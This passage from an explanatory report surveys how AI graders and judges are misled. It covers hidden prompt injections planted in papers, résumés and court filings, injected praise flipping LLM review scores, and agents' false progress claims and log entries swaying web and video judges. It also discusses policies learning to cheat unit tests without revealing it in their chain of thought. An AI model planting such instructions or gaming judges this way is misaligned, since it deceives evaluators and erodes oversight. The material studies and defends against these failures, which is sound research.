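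NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, did something similar that year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer who sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents and saw some of the hidden text that way. He blamed the authors for it and at first rejected the paper.

Authors have also continued to hide instructions in their papers. Lin's searches in July 2025 found none in published, peer-reviewed papers, but in November 2026 Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that some contained them. That month, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper with hidden instructions in its data availability statement. The paper's authors admitted to planting them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*.

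The technique has also spread beyond science. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study that found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés. It also describes a plaintiff who hid instructions in a US court filing in July 2026 and was sanctioned. Masnick and Moody's *prompt injection* quotes a Louisiana judge who had warned of this a year earlier, because a tool that summarizes a legal brief reads all the text in the file, including text people cannot see.

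### Words that only the model received

A PDF stores characters together with their colour, size and position. Software that converts it to plain text keeps the characters and drops the rest, including the white colour that hid the instruction. The conversion was meant to simplify the paper for the model, but it also showed the model words that no human reader saw.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested which tools pass such text on. Optical character recognition (OCR) normally reads characters from an image of the page. Mistral's OCR tool accepts either a PDF or an image, and the result depended on which format it was given.

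| Tool | White text | Tiny text |
|---|---|---|
| PyMuPDF | Passed on | Passed on |
| Mistral OCR, given the PDF | Passed on | Passed on |
| Mistral OCR, given an image | Not passed on | Not passed on |
| ChatGPT website | Passed on | Passed on |
| Gemini website | Not passed on | Not passed on |

Lin suggests a check that uses this difference. A program extracts the text from the file, runs OCR on an image of each page and compares the results. Words that appear only in the file's text are probably hidden.

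A policy that writes plain text can't hide words in white type, but one that produces web pages, slides or PDFs could hide them in a comment or outside the visible area. The developer can keep hidden words from reaching the judge by building its view from an image of what the user will see. That view would also omit some things the user does receive, such as the formulas behind a spreadsheet or the address behind a link.

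An image does not protect against persuasive wording in the visible text. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording a paper's abstract can raise its AI review scores even if the science stays the same. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original review had suggested rejection. It raised the rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Scores for soundness and significance also rose.

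A policy in training seems more likely to find this route than to write an order to its extractor, because every output has wording that can vary, while ordinary writing rarely contains orders to a summarizer. Gal's rewording is also hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, so a filter would have trouble removing it.

### The rating changed more than the summary

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model filled in a form with fixed fields for a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and an overall rating. Keuper added two sentences that praised the paper and asked for high scores, or two that condemned it and asked for low scores. The table shows how often five of the models gave a rating of "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

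| Model | No added text | Praise | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |

Llama hardly reacted, but 56% of its ratings were numbers that the form did not allow. The two other models that hardly reacted had even higher error rates. Keuper speculates that following instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate. If so, the extractor that best follows a developer's instructions is also the easiest to manipulate. But these results probably overstate the danger of text buried in a document, because Keuper put the added text before the paper in the user's message, where a model could mistake it for the user's own request.

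The added text had little effect on the summaries but measurably shifted the lists of strengths and weaknesses. The fields that called for more evaluation were easier to influence, which is a good reason to ask an extractor what an output contains and let the judge assess its quality. Keuper converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that its distance from human summaries of the same paper barely changed. But this is a coarse measure. "The method works" and "the authors claim that the method works" could have very similar embeddings, although the difference matters a great deal when judging the output.

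The ICML organizers tested obedience more directly shortly before the submission deadline, and most models included the planted phrases more than 80% of the time. An extractor that did the same would give the judge a sentence that the policy chose. Lin cites earlier work with a success rate of 98.6% across several models, but found in a brief trial that hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Asking the extractor to look for faults may therefore help, although one brief trial is weak evidence.

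All these rates concern instructions. Neither Keuper nor the ICML organizers measured how often a summary repeats an invented result as fact. That rate would be more useful to a developer whose policy never addresses the extractor.

### Restricting what the extractor can write

Since the extractor may be misled, a developer can limit what it passes on, for example by allowing only values from a closed list. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such lists when diagnosing failures in large computer systems. It breaks each possible explanation into claims, and models acting as experts mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. The investigation ends as resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence.

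Twelve claims with three possible verdicts each allow $3^{12}$, or 531,441, records, while a 200-character free-text field of lower-case letters and spaces allows about $10^{286}$. The verdicts cannot contain an argument, and a program can compare explanations without a judge. Bi and colleagues rank explanations by the number of supporting verdicts minus the number of contradicting ones.

Bi and colleagues' full record is much less restrictive, because it also includes free-text descriptions of the evidence and a written rationale for each verdict, which engineers need to check the diagnosis. They did not design the record to resist manipulation, and a developer who wanted that would have to withhold these fields from the judge. The structure did not make the diagnoses worse. On 66 real incidents, a judge gave the system an average outcome score of 57.7, compared with 51.0 for a matched version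 without the record.

A closed list can't stop the extractor from choosing the wrong value. Keuper's review form allowed only six ratings, and every rating Gemini 2.5 Pro gave was one of the six, but two added sentences put all of its ratings on the accepting side, or all of them on the rejecting side. The list keeps the policy's prose away from the judge, but an extractor that follows the policy's instructions can still mark every claim as supported.

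Requiring exact quotations prevents the extractor from inventing evidence. The extractor may return only passages from the output, and a program confirms that each one appears there, as the script in *OPD Before RL* does for a grader's evidence. But the judge is then reading the policy's own words again, including any requests for a high score. A quotation can also mislead when the extractor cuts it short. For example, "the filter removes lead" is an exact quotation from "No trial has shown that the filter removes lead". When the fault is an omission, such as a missing comparison group, the extractor has nothing to quote.

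Security researchers have also developed ways to quarantine a model that reads untrusted text. In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023, one model reads emails or web pages but cannot act, and a second model plans the actions without reading that text. The second model refers to the first model's results by labels such as "summary 1", and an ordinary program replaces the labels with their contents. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this idea. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program, and the quarantined model returns values of specified types. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before an action uses it.

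These designs protect an assistant because it can often forward or save a text without understanding it. But a judge has to base its score on the content, so a persuasive sentence in the quarantined model's free-text summary can still affect the score, even if it is labeled as data. Quarantine therefore protects the judge from persuasion only if the quarantined model's output is also restricted to a few values.

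| Design | What the judge receives | How a policy could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Counts, flags and set fields | Do more of whatever the program counts |
| Closed list | One of a few values per question | Mislead the extractor into choosing a better value |
| Exact quotations | Passages from the output | Write persuasive passages that the extractor selects |
| Quarantined model | Typed values, or text labelled as data | Influence the values or the text |

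### A session reduced to counts and flags

A fixed program can't follow instructions in the text it processes, and *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a program can cut from what a judge sees. The team, at PayPal, wanted to select training data from about 148,000 records of coding sessions between engineers and an AI assistant. A judge answers three questions about each session: whether it is coding work, whether it belongs to the company's own field, and which of eight kinds of work it involves. Like Jev in Priest's complaint study, the judge returns a probability for each permitted answer.

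A script without a language model prepares each session for the judge. It keeps:

- the first 200 characters of the opening request
- the number of turns, tool calls and errors
- how often the assistant used each tool
- the file types it touched and any frameworks the script detected
- whether a test run, a build, or a commit or push to the code repository took place

The script drops the rest of the user's request and any later messages from the user. It also drops the assistant's replies and explanations, the code itself, the text of error messages and the order of events. The judge can see that the assistant ran a test but not whether the test passed. The only prose left is the user's, so the assistant can't write anything to persuade the judge.

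On 200 held-out sessions, two versions of the judge agreed with a larger model's labels 83–85% of the time on whether the session was coding, 91–92.5% on the company's field, and 68–69.5% on the kind of work. But the larger model had read the same shortened records, so these figures don't measure how much information the script removed. Other results give some idea of that loss. For 28 of the 200 sessions, the script produced the same record as it did for a training session, so the judge cannot tell the two apart. One version recognized only 2 of the 18 sessions in which the assistant added a new feature, and the other recognized 3. Weng and colleagues explain that counts and file types often don't show whether an edit adds a feature or changes an existing one.

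This loss may be acceptable for sorting sessions by topic, but the record would be nearly useless as a reward for good programming, because a policy could run an empty test to set the test flag and the judge would have no code to inspect. Weng and colleagues did not use the record as a reward, so its behaviour under training pressure is unknown.

### The most accurate extractor as a reward

For arithmetic, a fixed program can extract the answer. A small experiment published as a forum post tested whether the most accurate extractor also gives the best reward. The author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems with three different extraction rules. One accepts the correct number anywhere in the response, another takes the last number, and the third takes only a number inside answer tags.

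To measure each rule's accuracy before training, the author had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in 500 responses and compared the rule's answers with Claude's. The last-number rule had the highest F1 score. The author then trained one policy with each rule and tested it. Claude graded 50 answers that the policy produced by always choosing the most likely next token, and the last-number rule graded answers that the policy produced with the usual random sampling.

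| Rule used as the reward | F1 before training | Correct, most likely tokens | Correct, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 46% | 26.5% |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.813 | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 0.938 | 32% | 32.5% |
| Number inside tags | 0.473 | 48% | 28.2% |

The most accurate rule produced the worst policy on the first test, but the evidence is weak. Each policy comes from a single training run, and the drop from 46% to 32% amounts to seven questions. With random sampling, the last-number policy improved on the untrained model and came second. The experiment used one very small model and has not been peer reviewed. The result is a small reason not to assume that the most accurate extractor will also train the best policy, but it doesn't justify preferring an inaccurate one.

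The run with answer tags shows how an extractor can make progress look larger than it is. The reward rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but the share of responses with tags also rose, from 41.7% to 89.0%. Among tagged responses, the share with the correct answer rose only from about 24% to 30%. If that share had stayed at 24%, the extra tags alone would have raised the reward to about 21%, which is roughly two thirds of the total gain. A developer can separate the two effects by logging both how often the extractor finds an answer and how often the answer is right.

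## Web agents judged with and without their own reasoning

When an agent works in a web browser, the browser can save a screenshot after every click and the software running the agent logs each click, so no extractor has to write the evidence. A developer can therefore remove the agent's account of its work and still show the judge what happened. Judges are easily misled when they read this account. Without it, they still accept many failed runs and can miss successes that the account would have explained.

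### What a run contains

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, define a web trajectory as a sequence of observations, reasoning and actions:

$$o_1, (r_1, a_1), o_2, (r_2, a_2), \ldots, o_n$$

Here $o_i$ is the state of the browser at step $i$, $r_i$ is the agent's reasoning about what to do next, and $a_i$ is the action it takes. Each observation $o_i$ includes a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and headings. Many agents also end with a response to the user.

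The agent writes its reasoning and final response, and it can claim anything in them. It also chooses its actions, but a click recorded in the log did happen. The observations come from the browser, although a screenshot also shows any text the agent typed into a search box or posted on a forum.

### A judge that hardly needs to see the page

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, had six experts label them, and tested 12 judges. None reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One script required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

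The judge that Lù and colleagues designed reads the agent's reasoning and actions, along with the last page in one or both formats. They varied the format with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| View of the last page | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 73.9 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5 | 86.1 |
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 |

The screenshot gave the best precision, and adding the tree lowered it. Without any view of the page (first row), the judge lost less than four points of precision, so it was probably relying mainly on the agent's reasoning and actions.

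The individual errors support this reading. One agent was supposed to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right item, and a judge without the screenshot accepted the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning. Both agents were wrong about their own work and had not learned to deceive a judge.

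### Selecting the screenshots that matter

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, left the narration out. Their judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating for a restaurant search.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots below a threshold drop out.
3. It reads the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the action history, and returns success or failure.

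WebJudge leaves out the agent's reasoning and final response, partly because some agents don't reveal their reasoning and others give no final response. Xue and colleagues had also noticed that final responses often contained invented claims. They compared WebJudge with three earlier methods on runs by six agents, using 300 tasks on live websites. The table shows how often each method agreed with human labels.

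| Method | Narration that the judge reads | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) | Agreement with o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | Reasoning | 66.9 | – |
| WebVoyager | Final response | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final response | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebJudge | None | 83.6 | 85.7 |

A small model trained to select the screenshots raised WebJudge's agreement to 87.0%. On the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge with GPT-4o reached a precision of 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best judge Lù and colleagues tested. With o4-mini, WebJudge's precision was 82.0%, but it also rejected many successful runs.

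The ranking fits the idea that narration misleads judges, and Xue and colleagues attribute many of WebVoyager's false accepts to invented claims in final responses. But the methods also use different screenshots. Autonomous Evaluation gives the judge only the last one, while WebVoyager provides them all, which can overload the judge when a run has more than 100. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of hiding narration from that of choosing better screenshots.

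Later work still uses this design. *FocusMem* (2026) describes WebJudge with a relevance threshold of 3, a limit of fifty screenshots and no access to the agent's final answer. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge built on the newer Qwen3.5-27B agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 runs (86.0%), accepting 7 failures and rejecting 14 successes. This agreement rate is about the same as in 2025, though the runs and labels differ.

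Screenshots can also leave out evidence that a judge needs. *EvoWeb* (2026) uses a browser agent to test web applications built by coding agents, and compares its scores with those of human annotators. The agent and the annotators agreed on 95.0% of 261 tests that people could assess from screenshots, but on only 38.5% of 39 tests that required people to inspect the live application. Although the second group is small, the gap is very large. Xue and colleagues' annotators worked from screenshots and action histories, as WebJudge does, so their agreement rates could easily fail to reflect this kind of error.

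### The same clicks with different reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of an agent's reasoning on judges' verdicts. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning in 800 recorded runs, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. The correct verdict for each run therefore stayed the same. Nine vision-language models judged the runs with the original reasoning and with the rewritten reasoning.

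Two kinds of rewrite changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content so that the agent claimed progress it had not made, blamed invented faults in the website, or quietly redefined the task. In one run, the agent had to book a stay from March 30 but clicked March 31. When its reasoning was rewritten to state that it had selected March 30, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success.

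The confident style raised the false accept rate by 5 to 10 points. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and the small open model GLM-4.1V. The careful style had relatively little effect. The next table shows how false progress claims affected four of the judges, including when the prompt told them not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly.

| Judge | False accepts, original reasoning (%) | Rise with false progress claims (points) | Rise with a warning (points) |
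|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9 | 36 | 32 |

The warning helped most where the problem was already smallest. A judge's accuracy on the original runs gave little indication of how vulnerable it was to false claims. o4-mini had an F1 score of 0.87 on those runs and GPT-4o had 0.85, but false claims raised GPT-4o's false accept rate more than three times as much as o4-mini's.

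The researchers also tried WebJudge's key points as a rubric. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning, and several still had double-digit rises. The result is not evidence against WebJudge's restriction, because rewritten reasoning can only change a verdict if the judge sees it. More computation helped somewhat, and the effect of false progress claims shrank by more than a third when Claude Sonnet 4 could think for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

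Weak vision is only part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, false progress claims still raised GPT-4o's false accept rate by 17.5 points. The judge often accepted the agent's claims even though the captions contradicted them.

Another model wrote the false claims, so these figures measure how easily judges are misled, not how often agents would mislead them. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers ran two agents on 50 web tasks and told one to use confident language and play down problems. Both agents succeeded about equally often, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points with GLM-4.1V and 22.9 with GPT-4o. An instruction about tone was enough to mislead the judges, and a policy in training could learn the same tone because it earns more reward.

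None of the nine judges is newer than 2025, and current models may well do better. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were the most robust judges in the study and the best at using visual evidence. But newer closed models have also ignored tool logs when judging video-making agents, so a developer should test a new judge before trusting it with an agent's narration.

### What the judge loses without the reasoning

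*Gaming the Judge* also tested judges that received none of the agent's reasoning. Recall fell for many of them, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini, and precision barely improved. The researchers conclude that hiding the reasoning makes judges stricter without making them better at telling success from failure. They suspect that a judge often can't interpret a logged action such as "click 147" without the agent's explanation.

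This test used the agents' original reasoning, which nobody had optimized to fool a judge, so it measures the drawback of the restriction but not its main benefit. The published rates imply that 440 of the 800 runs succeeded and 360 failed, which allows a rough comparison. For o4-mini, false progress claims would add about 27 false accepts, while hiding the reasoning would make the judge miss about 57 more successful runs. For GPT-4o, the false claims would add about 98 false accepts.

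For a one-time evaluation with o4-mini, showing the reasoning could be the better choice. In training, accepting a false claim does more harm than wasting a good example by rejecting a success, because it teaches the policy to make more false claims, and the 27 would rise. A developer who uses the judge's score as a reward therefore has good reason to hide the reasoning and accept the lower recall.

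Some of the lost recall may also be recoverable. A program can look up element 147 in the page structure and write "clicked the button labelled Go", which describes the action without using the agent's reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* did not test this, so how much recall it would restore is unknown.

### Judges that agree without being persuaded

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) withheld the agent's reasoning from judges and showed them only the task, the screenshots and descriptions of the actions, with details from the page structure. The judges still accepted many failed runs. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias and found it in every model they tested, on tasks in web browsers and desktop applications.

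Asking a judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote didn't help, because its individual verdicts on failed web runs were correct only 48% of the time, so the vote tended to settle on the wrong answer. The judges often had the knowledge of what a good run should look like but didn't apply it when shown a plausible run. For example, they accepted a run in which the agent was told to buy the cheapest product of a certain type but took the first search result without sorting by price.

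Andrade and colleagues therefore split the judgement into two steps. The judge first sees only the task $q$ and the opening screenshot $o_1$, and writes down what a successful run should involve. It then judges the complete run $\tau$ against its own description $\hat k$:

$$\hat k \sim P(\cdot \mid q, o_1), \qquad \hat r \sim P(\cdot \mid q, \tau, \hat k)$$

The first step restricts the judge's input in an unusual way. The judge eventually sees the whole run, but it sets its expectations before the agent acts, so the agent can't influence them.

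| Judge | Failures caught, one step (%) | Failures caught, two steps (%) | Successes accepted, one step (%) | Successes accepted, two steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 78 | 90 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

The second step rejected far more failures than successes. The judge may have been right to reject some of those successes, because the benchmark's scripts accept an agent that buys the first result if it happens to be the cheapest, and a person would probably object that the agent got lucky.

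The better verdicts also helped agents while they worked. A web agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with feedback from a one-step judge and 54% with feedback from a two-step judge. Andrade and colleagues did not use the verdicts as a reward for reinforcement learning, and a policy trained that way could still learn to produce screenshots that match the judge's expectations. Even with both steps and no narration, GPT-5 missed 13% of failures.

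### Who should read the reasoning

The strongest argument for showing an agent's reasoning is that it can reveal intent that the agent's actions don't. An agent that edits a test file may be fixing a bug in the test or making broken code pass. The edit can look the same in both cases, but the reasoning may show which it is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning may contain information, such as an intent to misbehave, that training discourages a model from showing in its outputs. When OpenAI gave a monitor a coding agent's reasoning, actions and outputs, the monitor was very successful at catching attempts to subvert unit tests.

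But this works only while the reasoning stays candid, and rewarding the policy for its reasoning puts that at risk. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the policy writes that it will cheat, the policy can raise its reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Similarly, a web agent whose grader rewards confident claims of progress can raise its reward by claiming progress it hasn't made.

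OpenAI's policy is to keep its models' reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), away from the graders that set the reward. In May 2026, it disclosed that some of its training had broken this policy, affecting models including GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5, in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from evidence such as its reasoning, but it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. It kept the policy because it expects that enough optimization pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative. Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

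Keeping a model's reasoning away from the training signal is evidently hard in practice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. The post argues that this greatly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning as evidence of its intent.

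How quickly the damage would appear is less certain. OpenAI argues in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that current models have limited control over what they write in their chains of thought. This offers some reassurance about a model that wants to mislead a monitor, but less about training, which can reinforce a misleading habit even if the model never intends to mislead anyone.

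The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the grader and the other concerns a monitor. The grader's score changes the policy, so the grader should work from the screenshots and actions alone. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and alert a person, as long as its verdict does not feed into the reward. The developer has to avoid training against what the monitor finds. Such training mostly failed to stop the cheating in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments. Even discarding the flagged runs would put some pressure on the reasoning, since training would use only runs whose reasoning had passed the monitor.

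## Video-making agents judged on one type of evidence per requirement

A web agent's log entry for a click shows that the click happened, but an accurate entry in a video-making agent's log can still mislead a judge. "Status: success" after a call to a video generator means only that the generator returned a file, not that the woman in the video drinks from her mug as the user asked. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) measured how strongly such entries sway judges and proposed showing the judge only the type of evidence that can settle each requirement.

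### A judge inside a repair loop

Video generators produce short clips, so an agent that makes a longer video has to combine many of them. It typically works in a loop:

1. A language model turns the user's request into a plan of shots.
2. The agent calls a video generator for each shot, and a log records the call and its status.
3. The agent may add narration or subtitles, which it writes from the plan.
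4. A judge decides whether each clip meets the user's requirements.
5. If the judge rejects a clip, the agent changes something and submits it again.

The judge's verdict decides which clip the agent keeps and doesn't change any model's weights. But stopping at the first accepted clip still favours whatever the judge accepts, much as training on its verdicts does.

Some developers deliberately show the judge more than the clip. *Better Call CineCrew* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that also receives the clip's plan and a production memory of accepted images, fixed props and past failures. The judge in *VideoWeaver* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inspects both the log and the final video, because a flawed plan or a damaged intermediate file may not be visible in the result. On 200 cases, it agreed with human labels 92% to 99.5% of the time on five measures of the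 process, such as whether the agent made a plan, but only 68% to 80% of the time on six of the seven measures of the video itself. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of judging open-ended quality, but they did not test whether the log also influenced the verdicts on the video.

### The same frames with different text

Xu's test clips came from 40 prompts with two events each, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. Some versions replaced the second event with filler, such as the woman holding the mug and looking out of the window. Wan2.2, an openly available video generator, produced 180 clips. In about a third of the filler clips that Xu could assess, the second event appeared anyway, even when the prompt specified that the woman never drinks. Xu therefore labelled each clip by eye and discarded unclear ones, which left 50 clips with the requested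 event and 59 without it.

Xu, the paper's only author, labelled each clip from six frames, while the judges saw 16, so Xu could have missed a brief sip. Such errors would affect the absolute error rates but could not explain why a verdict changes when the frames stay the same.

Xu kept the frames and the requirement fixed and added a log, narration transcript or subtitle. The added text was either a claim that the event had happened or a description of a different action. A judge that relied only on the frames would give the same verdict every time. The table shows the percentage of clips each judge accepted.

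| Judge | Event missing: no text | Event missing: log claims success | Same log, told to use only the frames | Event present: no text | Event present: log contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 78 | 63 | 96 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19 | 90 | 54 | 96 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 83 | 41 | 82 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 14 | 12 | 98 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 88 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 88 | 88 |

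The open-weight Qwen judges accepted most of the failed clips when shown a log containing a claim of success. Telling them to judge only the frames helped, but they still accepted three to six times as many failures as they did without text. The log barely changed the closed judges' verdicts, but Xu could afford to run GPT-5.5 on only 67 clips and Claude Opus 5 on 26. Ten of Claude's clips lacked the event, so its 10% false-acceptance rate represents one clip.

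The log in this test recorded a successful tool call and an event check with the result "all events present: true". If a real checker had inspected the clip, trusting that result would be reasonable to the extent that the checker was accurate. In Xu's later repair experiment, the log contained only the plan and the generator's success status. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge still accepted 72% of failed clips, but the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 25%. Xu concludes that the log's influence does not shrink with model size, but that holds only for the log with the false check, because the larger judge was much better at disregarding a success status alone.

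### What the closed judges still trusted

GPT-5.4-mini was about as accurate as Qwen3-VL-8B when neither saw any text, so better vision doesn't explain why the log affected it less. Xu suspects that the Qwen models were trained on agent data in which tool outputs are nearly always right. But all three are Qwen models, so the weakness could be specific to that family rather than common to open-weight judges. The log also had little effect on DeepSeek-V4 when it judged from a written description of the frames, as VideoWeaver's judge can. It accepted 9% of the failed clips with a supportive log and 6% without one.

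Some kinds of text still misled the closed judges. A subtitle in the frames claiming that the event had happened raised GPT-5.4-mini's false accept rate from 12% to 27%. In another test, the judges decided whether two shots showed the same person in the same clothes, with 17 matching and 17 mismatched pairs. When a production-memory entry stated that the agent had reused the same character, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted every mismatched pair, up from 47% without the entry. When the entry stated that the agent had created a new character, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected every matching pair, and Claude Opus 5, which had accepted all 17 without the entry, rejected about four. Xu describes Claude as unmoved in this test, but that is true only of the mismatched pairs.

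Other research suggests that judges can neglect images even without an agent's log. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, a 2026 paper on how judges favour informative answers over correct ones, found that seeing the image improved the judges' accuracy only a little on two benchmarks. A developer can test a particular judge as Xu did, by pairing the same frames with different logs and counting how many verdicts change.

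### Why a near miss is easier to sell

Xu also tested the Qwen judges on real videos of distinct actions, such as applying lipstick or eye makeup. When the log wrongly listed the required action, false accepts rose only from 10–15% to 16–35%. When the log contradicted the correct action, acceptance of correct clips fell much more, from 80–89% to 10–21%. In a real system, one mislabelled shot in the log could therefore make an agent regenerate a good clip.

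A simple model explains why near misses produce more false accepts. Let $\ell$ be the judge's log-odds of accepting a clip from the frames alone, and let supportive text add a fixed amount $w$. The text then raises the probability of acceptance by

$$\sigma(\ell + w) - \sigma(\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the length correction for AlpacaEval. Take $w = 3$. If the frames clearly show a different action and $\ell = -6$, the probability rises from 0.2% to about 5%. If the woman is holding the mug near her mouth and $\ell = -1.5$, the same text raises it from 18% to 82%. Agents that repair their own videos will often produce near misses, so clear-cut test clips would make a judge look safer than it is.

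### A planner that never tried to cheat

To see how these errors affect a whole loop, Xu simulated repairs on 36 of the failed clips. Over up to four rounds, the agent could regenerate the clip (cost 1), add narration (cost 0.02), or ask the judge to check the clip and log the result (cost 0.05). Regeneration drew another labelled clip, which had an 85% chance of showing the event.

One planner, the language model Qwen3-VL-8B, could choose any action but chose to regenerate in all 13 of its decisions. At the end, the judge had accepted every clip, but only 28% showed the event, even though the agent had done nothing dishonest. The judge had accepted 26 of the 36 failures before the first repair, so the planner never got the chance to fix them.

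This sets a limit on any repair policy. Suppose every episode begins with a failed clip, and let $\alpha_0$ be the share that the judge accepts in the first round. Those episodes end with a failed clip. Even if the agent repairs all the others, the true pass rate $T$ cannot exceed the remaining share:

$$T \le 1 - \alpha_0$$

For the 8-billion-parameter judge, $\alpha_0$ is 0.72 and the ceiling is 0.28. A better planner, a better video generator or more rounds cannot raise the ceiling.

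Xu adds that an agent that always regenerates will reach the ceiling given enough rounds. That is slightly too optimistic, because the judge can wrongly accept a regenerated clip too. If each regeneration has an 85% chance of success and the judge still accepts 72% of failures, the expected true pass rate is about 0.25. So the simulation matched the ceiling exactly with a little luck, but the difference is only about one clip in 36.

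The 28% also applies only to videos that start out wrong. If a generator got 85% of its first attempts right, then with a 72% false accept rate on the rest, up to 89% of the final videos would be correct. A developer who saw that figure might not suspect that the repair loop was missing most of the errors.

Text in the log can also make the judge reject good repairs. The published rates imply that one of Xu's planners, which tries the cheapest action first, ended with about eight correct clips, and that the judge accepted only one of them. A likely reason is that the log still contained the self-check's FAIL verdict on an earlier clip.

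Adding more judges won't necessarily help if they all trust the same log. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses a chain of judges that must all accept an output. If a share $b$ of wrong outputs fools every judge in the chain, and a share $p$ of the original outputs is correct, then even with an unlimited number of judges, the share of accepted outputs that are correct cannot exceed

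$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, that limit is 83%. The formula assumes that the judges never reject a correct output. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but its practical advice fits Xu's results. A judge that uses different evidence can catch errors that another judge with the same blind spot would miss.

### One wrong verdict passed to the next judge

Many systems save money by using a cheap checker during the work and a stronger judge at the end. To imitate this, Xu had the 8-billion-parameter judge check each initial clip and added its verdict to the log. The 32-billion-parameter judge then read the log along with the frames. Its false accept rate in the first round rose from 0.25 to 0.69, and the true pass rate fell from 0.75 to 0.31. It accepted 25 of the 36 failures, almost as many as the 26 that the weaker judge had passed.

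Xu models how the error travels. Let $\alpha$ be a judge's own false accept rate, $\alpha_{k-1}$ the rate of the checker before it, and $p$ the probability that the judge adopts a wrong PASS on a clip it would otherwise have rejected. The judge's new false accept rate is

$$\alpha_k = \alpha + p\,(1-\alpha)\,\alpha_{k-1}.$$

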